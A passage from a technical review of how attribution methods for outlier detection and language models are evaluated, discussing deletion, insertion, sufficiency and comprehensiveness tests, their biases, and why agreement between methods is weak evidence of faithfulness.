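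Idé and Abe tested the method on outliers in public data about house prices and diabetes, and on a building's energy use. They show that its scores are easy to interpret, but the causes of the outliers in the public data weren't known, so these experiments can't show that the method finds causes more often than the alternatives.

### What a direct test would involve

None of these studies compares SHAP or gradients with the conditional scores of a model that is autoregressive across features. AnoLLM would be a natural model to test. A researcher could alter one value in each of many normal rows, then rank the columns by AnoLLM's scores in a single column order, by their average over 21 orders, and by how much the surprisal falls when a column's value is replaced.

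The choice of alterations would affect the result. A value drawn at random often looks rare even without the rest of the row, which favours scoring each column separately. A common value that is inconsistent with the rest of the row is a better test of a joint model.

In some of these clashes, such as July and snow, it is unclear which value is wrong. A method that happens to favour dates would do well if the researcher had altered the month but badly if they had altered the weather. Altering every column equally often, as Takeishi and Kawahara did on average by choosing at random, prevents this bias. The rows also need enough other columns to make the wrong value identifiable.

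### Deletion and insertion tests for language models

Researchers can plant a fact in a text, as Zhao and Shan did with Tennessee and Nashville, but they usually don't know which words a language model relied on. Most tests therefore change the input and check how the prediction changes.

Suppose a news report has two sentences, A and B, that might have led a model to write "appeal". The model gives the word a probability of 0.40 with both sentences, 0.30 with only A, 0.10 with only B, and 0.04 with neither. The table compares an attribution that ranks A first with one that ranks B first.

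| Test | Measurement | A first | B first | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Average probability as sentences disappear, highest-ranked first | 0.07 | 0.17 | Lower |
| Insertion | Average probability as sentences appear, highest-ranked first | 0.35 | 0.25 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top sentence | 0.30 | 0.10 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top sentence | 0.10 | 0.30 | Lower |

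The attribution that ranks A first scores better on all four tests. The tests can give conflicting results when the text repeats information. If either sentence alone were enough to give "appeal" a probability of 0.40, that probability would stay the same whether the top-ranked sentence were removed or were the only one kept. Any ranking would then have the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency.

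These tests use only the order of the scores, so a token with a score of 0.9 counts the same as one with 0.3 if both are in the top group. The *soft* versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the scores themselves to set how much of each token's embedding to delete, instead of deleting whole tokens. For soft sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps each number in its embedding with probability 0.8. For soft comprehensiveness, it loses each number with that probability. Zhao and Shan used soft tests to evaluate ReAGent.

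Soft tests can reward uninformative attributions if the methods don't put their scores on the same scale. For example, an attribution that gives every token a score of 1 doesn't show which tokens matter, but it does extremely well on both tests because the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test deletes all of it.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order. In the sufficiency test, the first method keeps 80% of the input on average and the second only 30%, so the first will usually look better. A fair comparison has to rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same amount of the input.

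### How a test can favour one method

Some attribution methods compute almost the same quantity as the test used to evaluate them. For example, comprehensiveness for a single token is the fall in probability when that token is replaced, which is also the token's occlusion score. If both use the same replacement, no other method can score higher than occlusion on this test, however well it describes the model.

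The marginal methods had a similar advantage in the study by Siddiqui and colleagues. These methods choose features that look abnormal when an analyst sees no others, and the simulated analyst saw only the chosen features. Dropout measures how normal the record looks without a feature, which the test did not measure. The result is good evidence for showing features to an analyst in the order the marginal methods choose, but it is not evidence that the marginal scores are more faithful.

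The choice of replacement values can also decide which method wins. In the example of the two disagreeing thermometers, replacement values from an average day put the whole effect on the first reading, while values from a hot day put it on the second. A deletion test would therefore favor opposite attributions for the same record and model, depending on the replacements.

Text offers even more choices. A researcher can delete a word, mask it, swap it for a random word or use another model to generate a plausible substitute. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline might do well in a test that sets embeddings to zero, and ReAGent might do well in one that uses plausible substitutes. The evidence for a method is stronger if it does well with several kinds of replacement than if it does well with only one.

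A counterfactual edit, such as changing "upheld" to "rejected", avoids the broken grammar that deletion can cause. But it tests only the difference between the two words, which might be equally good evidence that a legal term comes next.

These problems are a reason to be cautious about results from a method's own developers. The papers on HETA, ReAGent and CAGE all report that their own method usually does best, and all rely partly on this family of tests. Their results may still be correct, but a result is more convincing if the test uses a different operation from the method, or if the researchers planted the cause themselves.

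### Why agreement is weak evidence

When there is no known cause, researchers sometimes check whether different methods agree. Idé and Abe did this for five outliers in each of three public datasets. They took the top quarter of features ranked by likelihood compensation and measured how many were also in the top quarter for other methods. The average overlap was 80% to 100% for LIME and 67% to 80% for Shapley values.

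The formulas explain much of this agreement, which is surprising because Idé and Abe had proved that these methods ignore the deviation. Likelihood compensation starts with no change to the inputs, and its first step is proportional to the deviation times the gradient. For a single record, the deviation is the same for every input, so this step ranks the features by the size of the gradient, which LIME also estimates. Idé and Abe also prove that Shapley values match Integrated Gradients, averaged over many baselines, up to the second-order terms. These methods would therefore often agree even if all were wrong about the cause.

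In the thermometer example, Integrated Gradients from the mean, occlusion by the mean and conditional scores with the second reading first also gave identical results, but only because each treats the second reading as normal. On a hot day with a faulty second thermometer, all three would be wrong.

Disagreement between methods isn't much easier to interpret. *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026), compares SHAP with the built-in feature scores of the flow-matching detector whose developers call its explanations intrinsic. The detector is not autoregressive. The thesis measures how similarly the two methods rank the features, concludes that they may reveal different aspects of a model's decisions, and recommends using built-in scores alongside SHAP. That may be sensible advice,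 but comparing rankings can't establish whether the built-in scores are right or, when the rankings differ, which method is wrong.
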